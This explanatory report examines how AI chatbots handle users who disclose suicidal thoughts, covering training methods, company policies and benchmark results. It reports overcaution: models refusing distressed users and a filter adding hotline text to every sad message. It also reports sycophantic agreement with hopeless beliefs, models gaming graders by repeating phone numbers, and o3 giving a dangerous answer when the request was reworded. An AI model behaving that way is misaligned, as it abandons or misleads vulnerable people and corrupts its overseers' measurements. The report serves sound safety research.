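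Samaritans' *Managing self-harm and suicide content online* (2020), written for platforms that host users' posts, says the internet can be "an invaluable resource" for people with suicidal feelings. Samaritans' *Developing and implementing self-harm and suicide content policies* asks each platform to tell users what they may post and what will happen if they break the rules. A chatbot company could similarly tell users what they may disclose, what will happen if they do, and who might read the conversation.

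The five criteria in Judd and colleagues' paper, which clinicians developed, come closest to a professional standard for chatbots. A reply should name the risk directly, show empathy or concern, encourage the person to reach out to others, give a specific resource, and invite them to keep talking. When the team reanalysed ratings by three clinicians, agreement was highest on whether a reply gave a specific resource (a kappa of 0.82) and lowest on whether it named the risk (0.64). A company that scored only the easiest criterion would measure whether replies included a resource, such as a phone number, and miss the other four.

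A reply could meet all five criteria without asking whether the person has already acted or helping them get away from the means of suicide, both of which crisis lines treat as urgent.

### A reply to Message B

The left-hand column of the table, read from top to bottom, is a complete reply to someone in the United States who has written that they have decided to act tonight. The reply applies the guidance above, but nobody has tested this wording.

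| Reply | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "I'm glad you told me. It sounds as if tonight feels unbearable, and I'm taking what you said about killing yourself seriously." | Acknowledges the distress and names suicide, so the person knows they can talk about it. They have already disclosed the intention, so asking whether they feel suicidal would suggest that nobody had read the message. |
| "Have you already done anything to hurt yourself today? If you have, please call 911 now." | Establishes immediacy. This comes early because a yes changes everything after it. |
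| "If you haven't, please move away from anything you might use, or go where other people are." | Puts distance between the person and the means. The chatbot doesn't need to know the method to ask for this. |
| "Then call or text 988 to reach a trained counsellor." | Gives one specific resource, with people who can assess the danger. |
| "Is there someone who could be with you tonight? I can help you work out what to say to them." | Involves another person and makes contacting them easier. |
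| "You can keep writing to me while you do this." | Keeps the conversation open without offering the chatbot as a substitute for the people in the two rows above. |

The reply is about 95 words long, and a person in great distress may not take in much more. NHS England notes that people in this state are likely to be less coherent and articulate. The reply leaves out general advice about sleep or exercise and any request for a promise. The full safety plan comes later.

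If the person has already hurt themselves, the chatbot should focus on getting them to call an ambulance. If they haven't, but don't want to call 988, it should ask what makes calling hard and keep trying to find someone they would be willing to contact. If they say they have reached a friend, it can ask whether the friend is on the way.

If a person at risk of suicide stops writing, a crisis counsellor can consult a supervisor and, as a last resort, ask emergency services to find the person, but a chatbot on its own can only wait for the next message.

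## Training models to support the person while withholding dangerous help

For years, developers mainly trained chatbots to decide whether to answer a message. OpenAI now also grades what the answer contains, so a model that declines to give a suicide method can still score highly for supporting the person in the same reply. The published results are encouraging, but most come from the companies' own tests, and OpenAI's main experiments with the new approach left out self-harm.

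### Why training on refusals was brittle

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, explain why the company changed its approach. Refusal training teaches a model to answer safe prompts in full and decline unsafe ones. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, how to set off a pyrotechnic device from a distance. It gave a detailed answer when they worded the question like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when they made it sound slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

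The same weakness could be worse in a conversation about suicide. A model might give a method to someone who asked in the neutral language of a nursing course, but answer someone who asked in despair with one sentence and no help.

### How safe-completions work

OpenAI calls its new method safe-completions. In the first of two training stages, it attaches the relevant safety policy to a prompt and instructs a reasoning model to consult the policy before answering. Another model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the original prompt, the recorded reasoning and the answer, leaving the policy text out of the prompt, so the model learns to apply rules it can no longer see. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 in much the same way, but with instructions to either comply or refuse. The new instructions offer three kinds of response:

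- **Direct answer**: a full answer to a harmless question.
- **Safe-completion**: general guidance without operational detail, when the topic is restricted but not forbidden.
- **Refusal with redirection**: a polite refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives.

Message E, from the parent of a child who self-harms, should get a direct answer. Messages C and D should both get a refusal with redirection, but what the model writes after declining has to differ, because one comes from a person in despair and the other from someone who wants to hurt a classmate. Messages A and B don't ask for anything, so a scheme designed for requests gives little guidance on them.

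The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used to base the score for safety prompts on whether the model had correctly refused. Now grading models give each reply two scores between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

Here s is the safety score, which is 1 for a reply that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline, minor violation. Helpfulness, h, can be direct, when the reply does what the user asked, or indirect, when it supports the user's well-being and goals in some other way, such as by suggesting a safer alternative.

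The table applies the formula to Message C, in which a person in despair asks how to do it. The scores are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Reply to Message C | Safety (s) | Helpfulness (h) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the method | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Declines the method and gives only a crisis line | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Declines the method, responds to the despair, asks about immediate danger and helps find someone to call | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
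| Gives the same support but lets slip part of a method | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

If the reward depended only on refusing correctly, training would not favor the supportive reply over "I can't help with that". With the new formula, the supportive reply gets nine times the reward of that refusal.

The formula works only if the scores are right, though. In this example, a warm reply that reveals part of a method still gets a higher reward than a one-line refusal. For suicide, a developer should probably give any reply that contains usable detail a safety score of 0. And if the safety grader misses a method because the model described it indirectly, the most dangerous reply could get the highest reward.

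### What OpenAI's experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and graded four replies to each. The model trained on safe-completions was safer on prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the others. Its safe replies were also more helpful, especially on malicious prompts, where their average helpfulness was more than one point higher on a four-point scale.

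Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared replies to 2,000 prompts, mostly chosen to test illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, but those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

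The prompts covered illicit acts, erotic content, hate and private information. The method would probably work for self-harm too, because it rewards the combination that a reply to Message C needs. But the four-point helpfulness scale would need to change, because it measures how much a reply helps with the user's stated goal. A reply that offers only "general well-being guidance" gets 2 out of 4, and an excellent reply to Message C might score no higher, since it deliberately does nothing for that goal.

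One part of OpenAI's policy on illicit acts would also be dangerous if a developer copied it into a policy on suicide. Under that policy, the model should disengage and politely refuse when someone clearly states an intention to cause harm, such as by blowing up a building, even if the information they want is harmless. Message B also clearly states an intention to cause harm, but its sender is the person in danger, and disengaging would leave them without support. OpenAI avoids this problem by giving each category its own policy.

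Other researchers are trying to improve refusals after training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes how to steer replies towards explanations and constructive alternatives while preserving the refusal. This approach makes more sense for Message C than suppressing refusal, which made replies riskier in most of Goel and colleagues' tests.

### How OpenAI's written rules changed

The graders need a policy to apply. OpenAI publishes its general rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec, which it has revised several times. Before that, it had internal guidelines. Fortune (2023) reported that the July 2022 version required ChatGPT to decline requests for inappropriate content such as hate or the glorification of violence.

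The first public draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) treated suicide differently from other forbidden topics. By default, refusals were supposed to be "kept to a sentence and never be preachy". But for mental health, the model was supposed to give people space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources where applicable, and not "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI therefore had a rule to continue these conversations before it had safe-completions, although its usual style of refusal fit that rule poorly.

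In September 2025 OpenAI updated that style to safe completion, according to its *Model Release Notes*, though the *Model Spec* still tells the model to refuse some requests. In October OpenAI expanded the section on self-harm. The *Model Spec* (2025) says the model "should never change or quit the conversation", which is firmer than the wording in the first draft. The model should also respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a serious risk, even if the person hasn't mentioned suicide. OpenAI's example is someone writing that everyone might be better off without them. Message A, from the person who wishes not to wake up, should also get a supportive response.

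The document also contains sample replies, some marked as violations. In one violation, the chatbot tells a suicidal person that it isn't a therapist, encourages them to find one and gives a crisis line. In another, it tells them to think positively, and in a third, it says it isn't comfortable with the topic and changes the subject. A bare referral is therefore inadequate under both OpenAI's rules and Goel and colleagues' definition of refusal.

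OpenAI's approved reply to someone who asks for a method declines in half a sentence, tells the person they aren't alone, gives the 988 number and offers to keep listening. That is close to what the sender of Message C needs. The approved reply to someone who says they might kill themselves is weaker. It acknowledges their pain, suggests contacting someone they trust and lists two crisis services, but it doesn't ask any questions. A crisis counsellor would want to know whether they had already hurt themselves. The reply also doesn't invite them to say more, which is odd because the same document forbids quitting the conversation.

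These rules differ in authority. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm has "Root" authority, which means nobody can override it in any conversation. The rule against quitting is in a section with "User" authority, near the bottom of the order, so a business that builds an app on OpenAI's models could presumably change it. A counselling service might do so to hand people over to its own staff, and a shop might do so to limit its chatbot to talking about shoes.

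In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. The model should refuse to help them conceal harm or take part in self-harm roleplay, and should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. The most recent update, in August 2026, dealt mainly with how the model should relate to teenagers.

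### Anthropic's guidance

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, published in December 2025, says Claude should respond with "care and compassion" and, where it can, direct people to human support, such as a helpline, a professional, or a friend or relative. Anthropic also describes feeling heard as critical to stabilising someone in a crisis, which is a good reason to respond to what the person wrote before giving them a helpline number.

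The two companies' rules are similar, but other developers' rules may be very different. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that brings together companies and outside groups, warns that chatbots detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways. It has chosen suicide and self-harm as the starting point for industry-wide guidance that developers could share.

### What goes into the training data

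A rule such as "never quit the conversation" doesn't specify what a model should write. OpenAI drew up detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations and used them to train and evaluate the model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed over several months. Some wrote ideal replies, which can serve as examples for a model to imitate. Others rated replies from different models or advised on the approach.

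Anthropic trains Claude by rewarding appropriate replies. It decides what is appropriate from people's feedback on how Claude should act and from material it generates based on its own ideas about Claude's character. Its in-house experts help decide how Claude should behave in sensitive conversations.

Preference data often consists of pairs of replies to the same message, with the better one labeled. The choice of pairs matters a great deal for suicide, because a model trained to refuse harmful messages can also refuse harmless ones with similar wording, as Lu and colleagues and Xue and colleagues found. A good set would keep the despair constant across messages and vary the request. The pairs in the table illustrate this, but they don't come from any company's data, and nobody has tested this set.

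| Message | Better reply | Worse reply | Lesson for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Despair, with no question (like A) | Responds to what the person wrote, asks directly about suicide and suggests someone to contact | Gives a phone number and nothing else | A referral alone is not enough |
| The same despair, with a question about methods (like C) | Withholds the method but gives the same support | Declines in one sentence | Refuse the question, not the person |
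| The same despair and question | Withholds the method but gives the same support | Sympathises and answers the question | Distress is no reason to give the method |
| A question about methods, with no sign of distress | Withholds the method and asks whether the person is thinking about suicide | Withholds the method and says nothing else | A person at risk may not mention it |
| Sadness about a breakup, with no sign of danger | Talks about the breakup | Adds a paragraph of crisis lines | Sadness alone is not an emergency |

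A novelist who asked a factual question about suicide methods would have to answer one unnecessary question. That seems a minor inconvenience, and worth it because the next person to send the same words might be suicidal.

Training on single messages isn't enough, because people reveal things over time. In some training conversations, the person should express despair early and ask about methods much later, after ordinary talk, so that the model learns to connect the two. Others should begin after the chatbot has responded badly, because good conversations alone don't show the model how to correct a bad response.

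### OpenAI's tests with clinicians

In October 2025 OpenAI reported how an updated GPT-5 performed after this work. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies, about 630 of them on self-harm and suicide, and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model followed OpenAI's guidelines 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of the guidelines had dropped by 65% in real traffic.

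OpenAI chose the test conversations because models were likely to fail them, so a 9% failure rate doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed 9% of suicidal users. The 52% reduction is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's failure rate. The rate could have fallen from about 10% to 5%, or from about 60% to 30%, which would still be terrible.

*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* pointed out a more basic problem with these figures. They show that the model did more of what OpenAI wanted, but not that OpenAI wanted the right thing. The clinicians' ratings help to judge that, but the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two people who each rejected half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. The model therefore followed OpenAI's guidelines more consistently than clinicians agreed on what a good reply is. This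 can happen because written guidelines settle questions on which clinicians still differ, such as how soon to bring up a crisis line.

If half the clinicians prefer a reply that asks about immediate danger first and half prefer one that begins with the person's feelings, a model trained on all their ratings together might produce a reply that does neither very well. It would be better to separate what nearly everyone agrees on, such as withholding the method and asking about danger, from matters of order and tone, where several answers are acceptable.

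OpenAI had previously acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in very long conversations. In the October tests, it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations, which it had selected because failure was highly likely. The comparison it published between models used conversations in which users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, so it is better evidence that the model kept withholding the method than that it still offered good support after a hundred messages.

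Training also let OpenAI use a faster model for conversations that showed acute distress. It had been moving them to its slower reasoning models, but after an update on 3 October, GPT-5 Instant did as well on them, so OpenAI began sending them there instead. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, so none of these numbers describes what a user would get today. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported in August that outside tests suggest newer models have continued to improve at recognising suicide risk.

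### Anthropic's tests in short and long conversations

Anthropic published three kinds of test in December 2025. The first used single messages it had generated. Some represented users clearly at risk, including people in crisis asking for methods, as in Message C. Some were harmless, such as questions about suicide prevention research. A third group was ambiguous and included fiction and indirect expressions of distress.

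The second test used longer conversations and checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions, offered resources without being overbearing, and avoided both refusing too much and revealing too much. For the third, Anthropic had newer models take over partway through real conversations that users had shared as feedback, in which an older Claude model had sometimes responded badly. Changing course at that point is harder because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have written already.

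| Model | Appropriate replies, clear risk in one message | Appropriate, longer conversations | Appropriate, continuing an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 scored within two points of its successor on the single-message test, but 30 points lower in longer conversations and 55 points lower when it had to recover from an earlier mistake. A company that tested only single messages would have missed most of Opus 4.1's problems and most of the improvement in its successor.

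Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of the harmless messages, or about one in 1,300, which suggests that they would rarely refuse researchers or the sender of Message E. Anthropic put indirect expressions of distress in the ambiguous group and did not publish a score for it, so the result doesn't show how the models respond to people who hint that they want to die. Message A would probably belong in that group.

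Deciding what role to play in an ambiguous conversation may be the hardest part. Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, found that Claude provides crisis resources when users signal suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but concluded that it often fails to judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer the person elsewhere. The organisation advises teenagers, who aren't allowed to use Claude.ai, not to rely on Claude for emotional support.

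### Support without agreement

A model rewarded for making people feel heard may learn to agree with them. If someone writes that their family would be better off without them, a reply can recognise how painful that belief is without accepting that it's true. Anthropic thinks its newer models did better in long conversations partly because they were better at this.

But Anthropic's tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, show how difficult the balance is. Anthropic had its models continue a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 16.5%. The small model Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, because Anthropic had trained it to push back more. Users sometimes found the pushback excessive, so Anthropic reduced it in Opus 4.5. These conversations weren't specifically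 about suicide, and Opus 4.5 did far better on the ones that were, at 91%. Still, tuning a model to please most users could make it less likely to contradict someone who feels hopeless.

The safe-completions formula doesn't automatically stop a model from agreeing with a person's reasons for dying. A reply that gently agrees that life won't get better contains no method and doesn't tell anyone to harm themselves, so a safety grader that checks for those things could give it full marks. So could a helpfulness grader that rewards warm language. The developer has to state in the policy that such agreement is a violation, and include examples subtle enough to train the graders to detect it.

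### Rules that clinicians wrote

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, gave clinicians control over the rules themselves. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and settled four checks for a chatbot's replies:

- If the person is in crisis or talking about self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis resource.
- If their distress is moderate or worse, it must refer them to a licensed professional.
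- It must never give instructions for taking a medication that it names.
- If they are talking about self-harm or disordered eating, it must not give a numerical target or affirm the behaviour, though it may always validate the emotion.

The team built a filter from these checks. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers fifteen factual questions about the message and the reply, and a text search for 988 or 911 supplies a sixteenth fact. Ordinary software then applies the rules to these facts to decide whether to let the reply through, add a referral or replace it with a fallback message. A developer can trace any verdict to a rule and a set of facts, which is rarely possible when a language model only labels a reply unsafe. The team also used a mathematical solver to prove certain properties of the rules, such as that the first check excludes disordered eating. But the filter can still reach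 the wrong verdict if the language model gets the facts wrong.

When the model couldn't determine a fact, the filter assumed the worst. On 500 harmless health prompts written to look risky, it left 56 replies unchanged and replaced 80. It added a referral line to the other 364, almost always because the model couldn't tell how distressed the person was. A chatbot with this rule ends up adding hotline text to every sad message. Each addition looks cautious, but a person who gets the same line after every message may stop reading it, even when they need it.

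An earlier version had replaced only 30 of the 500 replies. The team then revised the rules and reworded the factual questions, and the new wording caused most of the increase in replacements. When Lyu and colleagues told the clinicians about the drawbacks of the cautious default, the clinicians decided to keep it. Their decision is understandable because a less cautious setting might miss a suicidal person, but the team has no evidence that the default catches anyone such a setting would miss. The team says the filter isn't ready for users.

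Lyu and colleagues' filter also recognises only American crisis numbers. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people in Britain to Samaritans, but the filter would classify that reply as having no crisis resource.

The two clinicians agreed on whether a crisis resource was needed in 80 of 94 cases, but on the exact severity in only 59. In one case, it was unclear whether self-injury without suicidal intent should lead to a crisis resource. One clinician decided that it should, and the team wrote that into the first check. For 52 of the 94 cases, the team used the more experienced clinician's label. Two other clinicians might have written somewhat different rules, but the choices are visible, so people can dispute them.

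For comparison, the researchers gave Llama the same rules and had it judge the replies directly. It raised fewer false alarms than the filter about who needed a crisis resource, with 23 in 81 cases compared with the filter's 39. But it also flagged 55 of the 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911 as needing a crisis resource. When the researchers asked the same model whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, it identified one in 54 of them.

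Companies also use language models to score replies during training. A judge like this one would mark down good replies, and the model being trained might learn to repeat the phone number to raise its score. Llama 3.3 is an older model and the team used one main prompt, so a better judge might not make this mistake. Developers could also use ordinary software for the simplest checks, since it can find a phone number without error.

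That method can't settle the harder questions. The reply "I can't discuss this. Call 988 and see a licensed therapist" would pass all four of the clinicians' checks, but it would violate OpenAI's rules because it leaves the person with nobody to talk to in the meantime.

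## How current models perform when users disclose suicidal thoughts

The leading chatbot models now rarely refuse a person who discloses suicidal thoughts. In tests from 2025 and 2026, their more common failure was to recognise the danger but leave out something the person needed, such as asking whether the person was safe. Refusals and blocks are still common in some small models and in some systems that filter messages before they reach the model.

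### Why a refusal can pass a safety test

Many safety tests consist of dangerous requests, and a model passes by not complying. If such a test included Message B, from the person who has decided to act tonight, "I can't help with that" would pass, and so would an error message, because neither contains anything harmful. A company that trained its model to do well on the test could make the model worse for suicidal people.

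A count of refusals also doesn't show whether a chatbot declined safe questions or answered dangerous ones. For *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain, Cantor and colleagues gave three chatbots 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated for risk. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* that the chatbots did well on questions of very low and very high risk but were inconsistent on those in between. They declined some low-risk questions, including requests for support resources, and answered some dangerous ones. Making them refuse more often would have led them to answer fewer dangerous questions but decline more low-risk ones.

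Stamatis and colleagues put the same questions to newer models and to Ash, the mental-health chatbot. GPT-5.1 directly answered 79% of the questions rated high risk, the second-highest level, while GPT-5.2 directly answered 56% and Ash none. But Ash directly answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions, compared with 100% for the GPT-5 models. The researchers count fewer direct answers as safer, which makes sense only for the dangerous questions. An indirect reply to a harmless question can still be helpful, but this test can't show whether Ash's were.

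Older refusal tests have also become too easy. All seven systems in the study scored close to 100% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly unsafe requests, so the test no longer distinguishes good models from mediocre ones.

### What DistressBench measures

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that the AI data company Scale AI released in October, scores how models respond to a person in distress. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of its 718 conversations, which cover 23 kinds of distress, including suicidal thoughts, planning, self-injury, psychosis and grief. Of the conversations, 299 have one user message and nearly all the rest have three.

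Each conversation has its own criteria for a good reply, about ten on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drafted most of them from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafts, added 1,731 criteria of their own and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20, depending on how much it mattered in that conversation. A reply's score is the share of the total weight it earns:

S = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

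Here wᵢ is the weight of a criterion, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a conversation has three criteria: acknowledging the person's pain (weight 12), giving a crisis line (18) and suggesting a way to get through the next hour (10). A reply that meets the first two earns 30 of 40 points, or 75%.

A refusal can earn points for avoiding harmful advice, but it loses the points for everything it leaves out. An empty reply scores zero. In longer conversations, the model writes every reply, but only the last one counts toward the score.

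### What 25 models scored

Each model went through all the conversations three times. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest at 88.4%, the median was 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, scored lowest at 41.2%. Replies that the clinicians edited scored 98.7%. The clinicians could see the criteria, so this score shows that a reply can meet them but doesn't measure how well a clinician would do without seeing them.

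Few replies were complete. Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, but the median model did so in only 2.3%.

The criteria fall into seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What a good reply does | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | Says the chatbot isn't a clinician or a replacement for one | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| De-escalation | Offers practical steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
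| Actionable resources | Gives the right crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Identification | Recognises the distress and what kind it is | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Compassionate engagement | Shows empathy without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Harmless response | Suggests nothing dangerous | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Moralization | Avoids shaming or talking down to the person | 98.2% | 99.2% |

Models were very good at avoiding harmful or preachy replies, which is what older safety tests mostly measure. They were much worse at helping someone calm down.

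The low score for disclaimers is less worrying than it looks. Every conversation started with a disclaimer criterion because the drafting instructions asked for one, whether or not a clinician would have thought to include it. OpenAI's Model Spec includes "I'm not a therapist" in a sample reply that it marks as a violation. Removing the disclaimer criteria raised scores by at most 3.9 points and didn't change the models' ranking.

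Scores hardly varied with how far the person had gone towards acting, ranging from 70.0% for people who were planning to 71.9% for people who were already acting. Rein and colleagues take this to mean that models don't improve as a situation becomes more urgent. But the clinicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and may have demanded more in the urgent ones. If so, a model could have done more for the person in greater danger and still received the same score.

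### Recognising a crisis but leaving something out

Models met every criterion for recognising the crisis in 36,337 conversations, but in 12,824 of these (35.3%) they missed at least one resource criterion, such as mentioning a particular crisis service or safety step. Even Muse Spark 1.2 missed at least one in 15.9% of the conversations where it fully recognised the crisis.

That doesn't mean models abandoned a third of the people whose distress they recognised. The team took a random sample of 200 of these incomplete conversations and checked what the person had actually been offered:

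- 94.5% included some route to human help, and 77.0% named a crisis line or an emergency service.
- 18.0% had no route to help in the final reply.
- 8.0% had no route adequate to the danger the person had expressed.
- 5.5% had no route at all.

If the sample is typical, a model that recognised a crisis gave the user no way to reach human help about 2% of the time (5.5% of 35.3%). Models more often failed by giving generic advice where the clinicians wanted something specific.

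In about a fifth of the sampled multi-turn conversations, the model had mentioned human help earlier but not in its last reply. DistressBench counts this as a failure. That seems harsh if the person received a helpline number two messages ago and can scroll up, and a model trained to pass the benchmark would repeat the number in every reply. But someone whose distress is getting worse may need the reminder.

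Models mostly seem able to give better replies. The team showed 22 models their own inadequate reply beside one that met the missing criterion. In cases making up 85.0% of the lost weight, the model could pick out the reply that met the criterion when told what it was, but didn't choose that reply when asked only which was better. Inability to tell the two apart accounted for only 4.1%. When the missing item was a resource, models explicitly defended leaving it out in 39.4% of their explanations.

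A developer could therefore probably get more complete replies through clearer instructions or training. This experiment can't show whether those replies would also be better for the person, which is a clinical question.

### How far to trust DistressBench

A panel of three AI models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) judged every reply and decided by majority whether it met a criterion. On a sample of 75 conversations, the panel agreed with individual clinicians somewhat more (a kappa of 0.73) than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.64).

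Llama 4 Maverick is a strange choice of judge, because it came last in the benchmark and often failed to recognize a crisis. In the experiment with paired replies, it chose the clinicians' reply over a deliberately weak one only 66% of the time, while nearly every other model did so at least 90% of the time. The team excluded it from that analysis but kept it on the panel.

The choice of judges had little effect on the ranking. A second panel of three different judge models put the same five models on top in the same order, and no model moved more than two places. But the second panel's scores were 4.5 points lower on average, and it put the gap between recognition and resources at 37.3%, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

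The study also has a possible conflict of interest, because Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025 and Meta models took the top three places. The team found no sign that the Meta judge favoured these models. Scale AI is releasing half of the conversations, so outsiders will be able to check the results on that half.

Length is a more serious problem. Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, and Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. When the team adjusted the scores for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. That adjustment probably goes too far, since a crisis line or a safety plan takes up space. But people in great distress may not read 747 words. The clinicians' protocol in *Risk and Refusal* limits a crisis reply to about 150 words, and a model that followed it would probably score badly on DistressBench.

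The score is also only weakly related to clinicians' overall judgment. Replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for replies they wouldn't send. The same clinicians hardly agreed about which replies to send (kappa of about 0.05). A higher score means a reply contains more of what the clinicians listed, but it remains to be shown that such replies are better for the person.

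### VERA-MH and the question models don't ask

In DistressBench, the user's messages are fixed in advance, so the user can't react to a bad reply. *VERA-MH*, by Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the mental health company Spring Health, has a language model play the user instead. The model plays 100 invented people, 90 at some risk of suicide and ten at none, and each has two conversations with the chatbot. The simulated users can give up when a conversation makes no progress, and many did, apparently in frustration.

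An AI judge then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation. It rates whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI system. The most serious fault in each area determines the rating, so a chatbot can't make up for ignoring immediate danger by being kind.

The two benchmarks would sometimes score the same reply differently. VERA-MH marks a chatbot down for overwhelming the person with resources, asking unnecessary safety questions or seeing risk where there is none. A long reply that does well on DistressBench could lose marks on VERA-MH for overwhelming the person with resources. VERA-MH also excludes anything outside the text, including pop-ups and referrals to human staff, so Claude.ai's helpline banner would earn no marks.

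Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested whether the AI judge's ratings could be trusted. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The judge agreed with the clinicians' majority view about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (0.81 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). But when two clinicians disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

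The failures were mostly omissions. In half of the conversations, the judge found that the chatbot had not properly checked whether the person was suicidal or unsafe. In 23%, it did not direct the person to mental health care and encourage them to contact someone they trusted. It gave information about possible methods in only 2%.

These were older models, and clinicians found the simulated users' writing style only somewhat realistic. In just over a third of ratings, the users' openness about their suicidal thoughts matched the level the researchers had specified. VERA-MH may therefore test responses to hints and partial disclosures less well than its designers intended.

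Rein and colleagues report that when Bentley's team later ran VERA-MH on ten general-purpose models, none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding people to human care. Nepal and colleagues found that first replies almost always recommended outside help, but VERA-MH also expects the chatbot to address whatever is stopping the person from getting that help, which models rarely ask about.

A benchmark by the startup mpathic had similar results. GPT-5.2 ranked best at avoiding harm, but evaluators noted that it wasn't always proactive enough, GeekWire reported.

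*Between Help and Harm* (2025) concludes that how developers align a model and build its safeguards matters more in a crisis than its size or whether it is open. The DistressBench results fit this conclusion. Meta made both the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked models, and Muse Glimmer 30B, a fairly small model judging by its name, came third, ahead of every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

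### Whether to invite the person to keep talking

The tests use different standards for whether a chatbot should encourage a suicidal person to continue the conversation. In the October 2025 evaluation by Judd and colleagues, 43 therapists and trainees played five fictional clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each message revealed one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, and the therapists assessed every reply.

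OLMo-2 nearly always expressed empathy and suggested getting support, but it named a specific resource only 41% of the time and invited the person to continue in just 14% of its replies. As the person revealed more, it became more likely to acknowledge the risk but less likely to invite them to continue, so it seems to have withdrawn as it detected more danger.

The researchers consider this withdrawal a hazard because the person might feel rejected. Peart and colleagues appear to interpret the same figure in the opposite way. In their summary of the study, they report that 14% of replies "still encouraged the user to continue interacting", and they seem to treat this encouragement as the problem.

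Companies have also made different choices about whether their models encourage the person to keep talking. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compares six general-purpose models from 2025 and finds that only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited further dialogue, while the other four rarely or never did. Sentio suggests that continuing the conversation might give the person more time to reach a human, but that a chatbot unable to ensure their safety might do better to stop and insist on human help. It is still unknown which approach reduces risk.

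A benchmark could avoid much of this dispute by scoring the invitation together with the text around it. A test that checks only for an invitation would give the same score to "Keep writing to me while you call 988", which is a good invitation, and "you can always talk to me instead", which is a bad one.

### Test prompts and real conversations

Test prompts can make models look much more dangerous than they are in ordinary use. Stamatis and colleagues gave Ash and six general-purpose models prompts designed to draw out harmful advice. On the suicide and self-harm prompts, 44% of GPT-5.1's replies were harmful, compared with 29% for GPT-5.2, 12% for GPT-5 and 0.4% for Ash. When the researchers added "This is for a presentation", the share rose to 10% for Ash and 54% for GPT-5.1.

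The audit of 20,000 real conversations found far fewer problems, but it covered only Ash, so it can't show that GPT-5.1 is safer in practice than those prompts suggest. The tests also left out any extra protection ChatGPT adds around the model. Ash's maker employs most of the authors and has an obvious interest in a result that puts Ash ahead.

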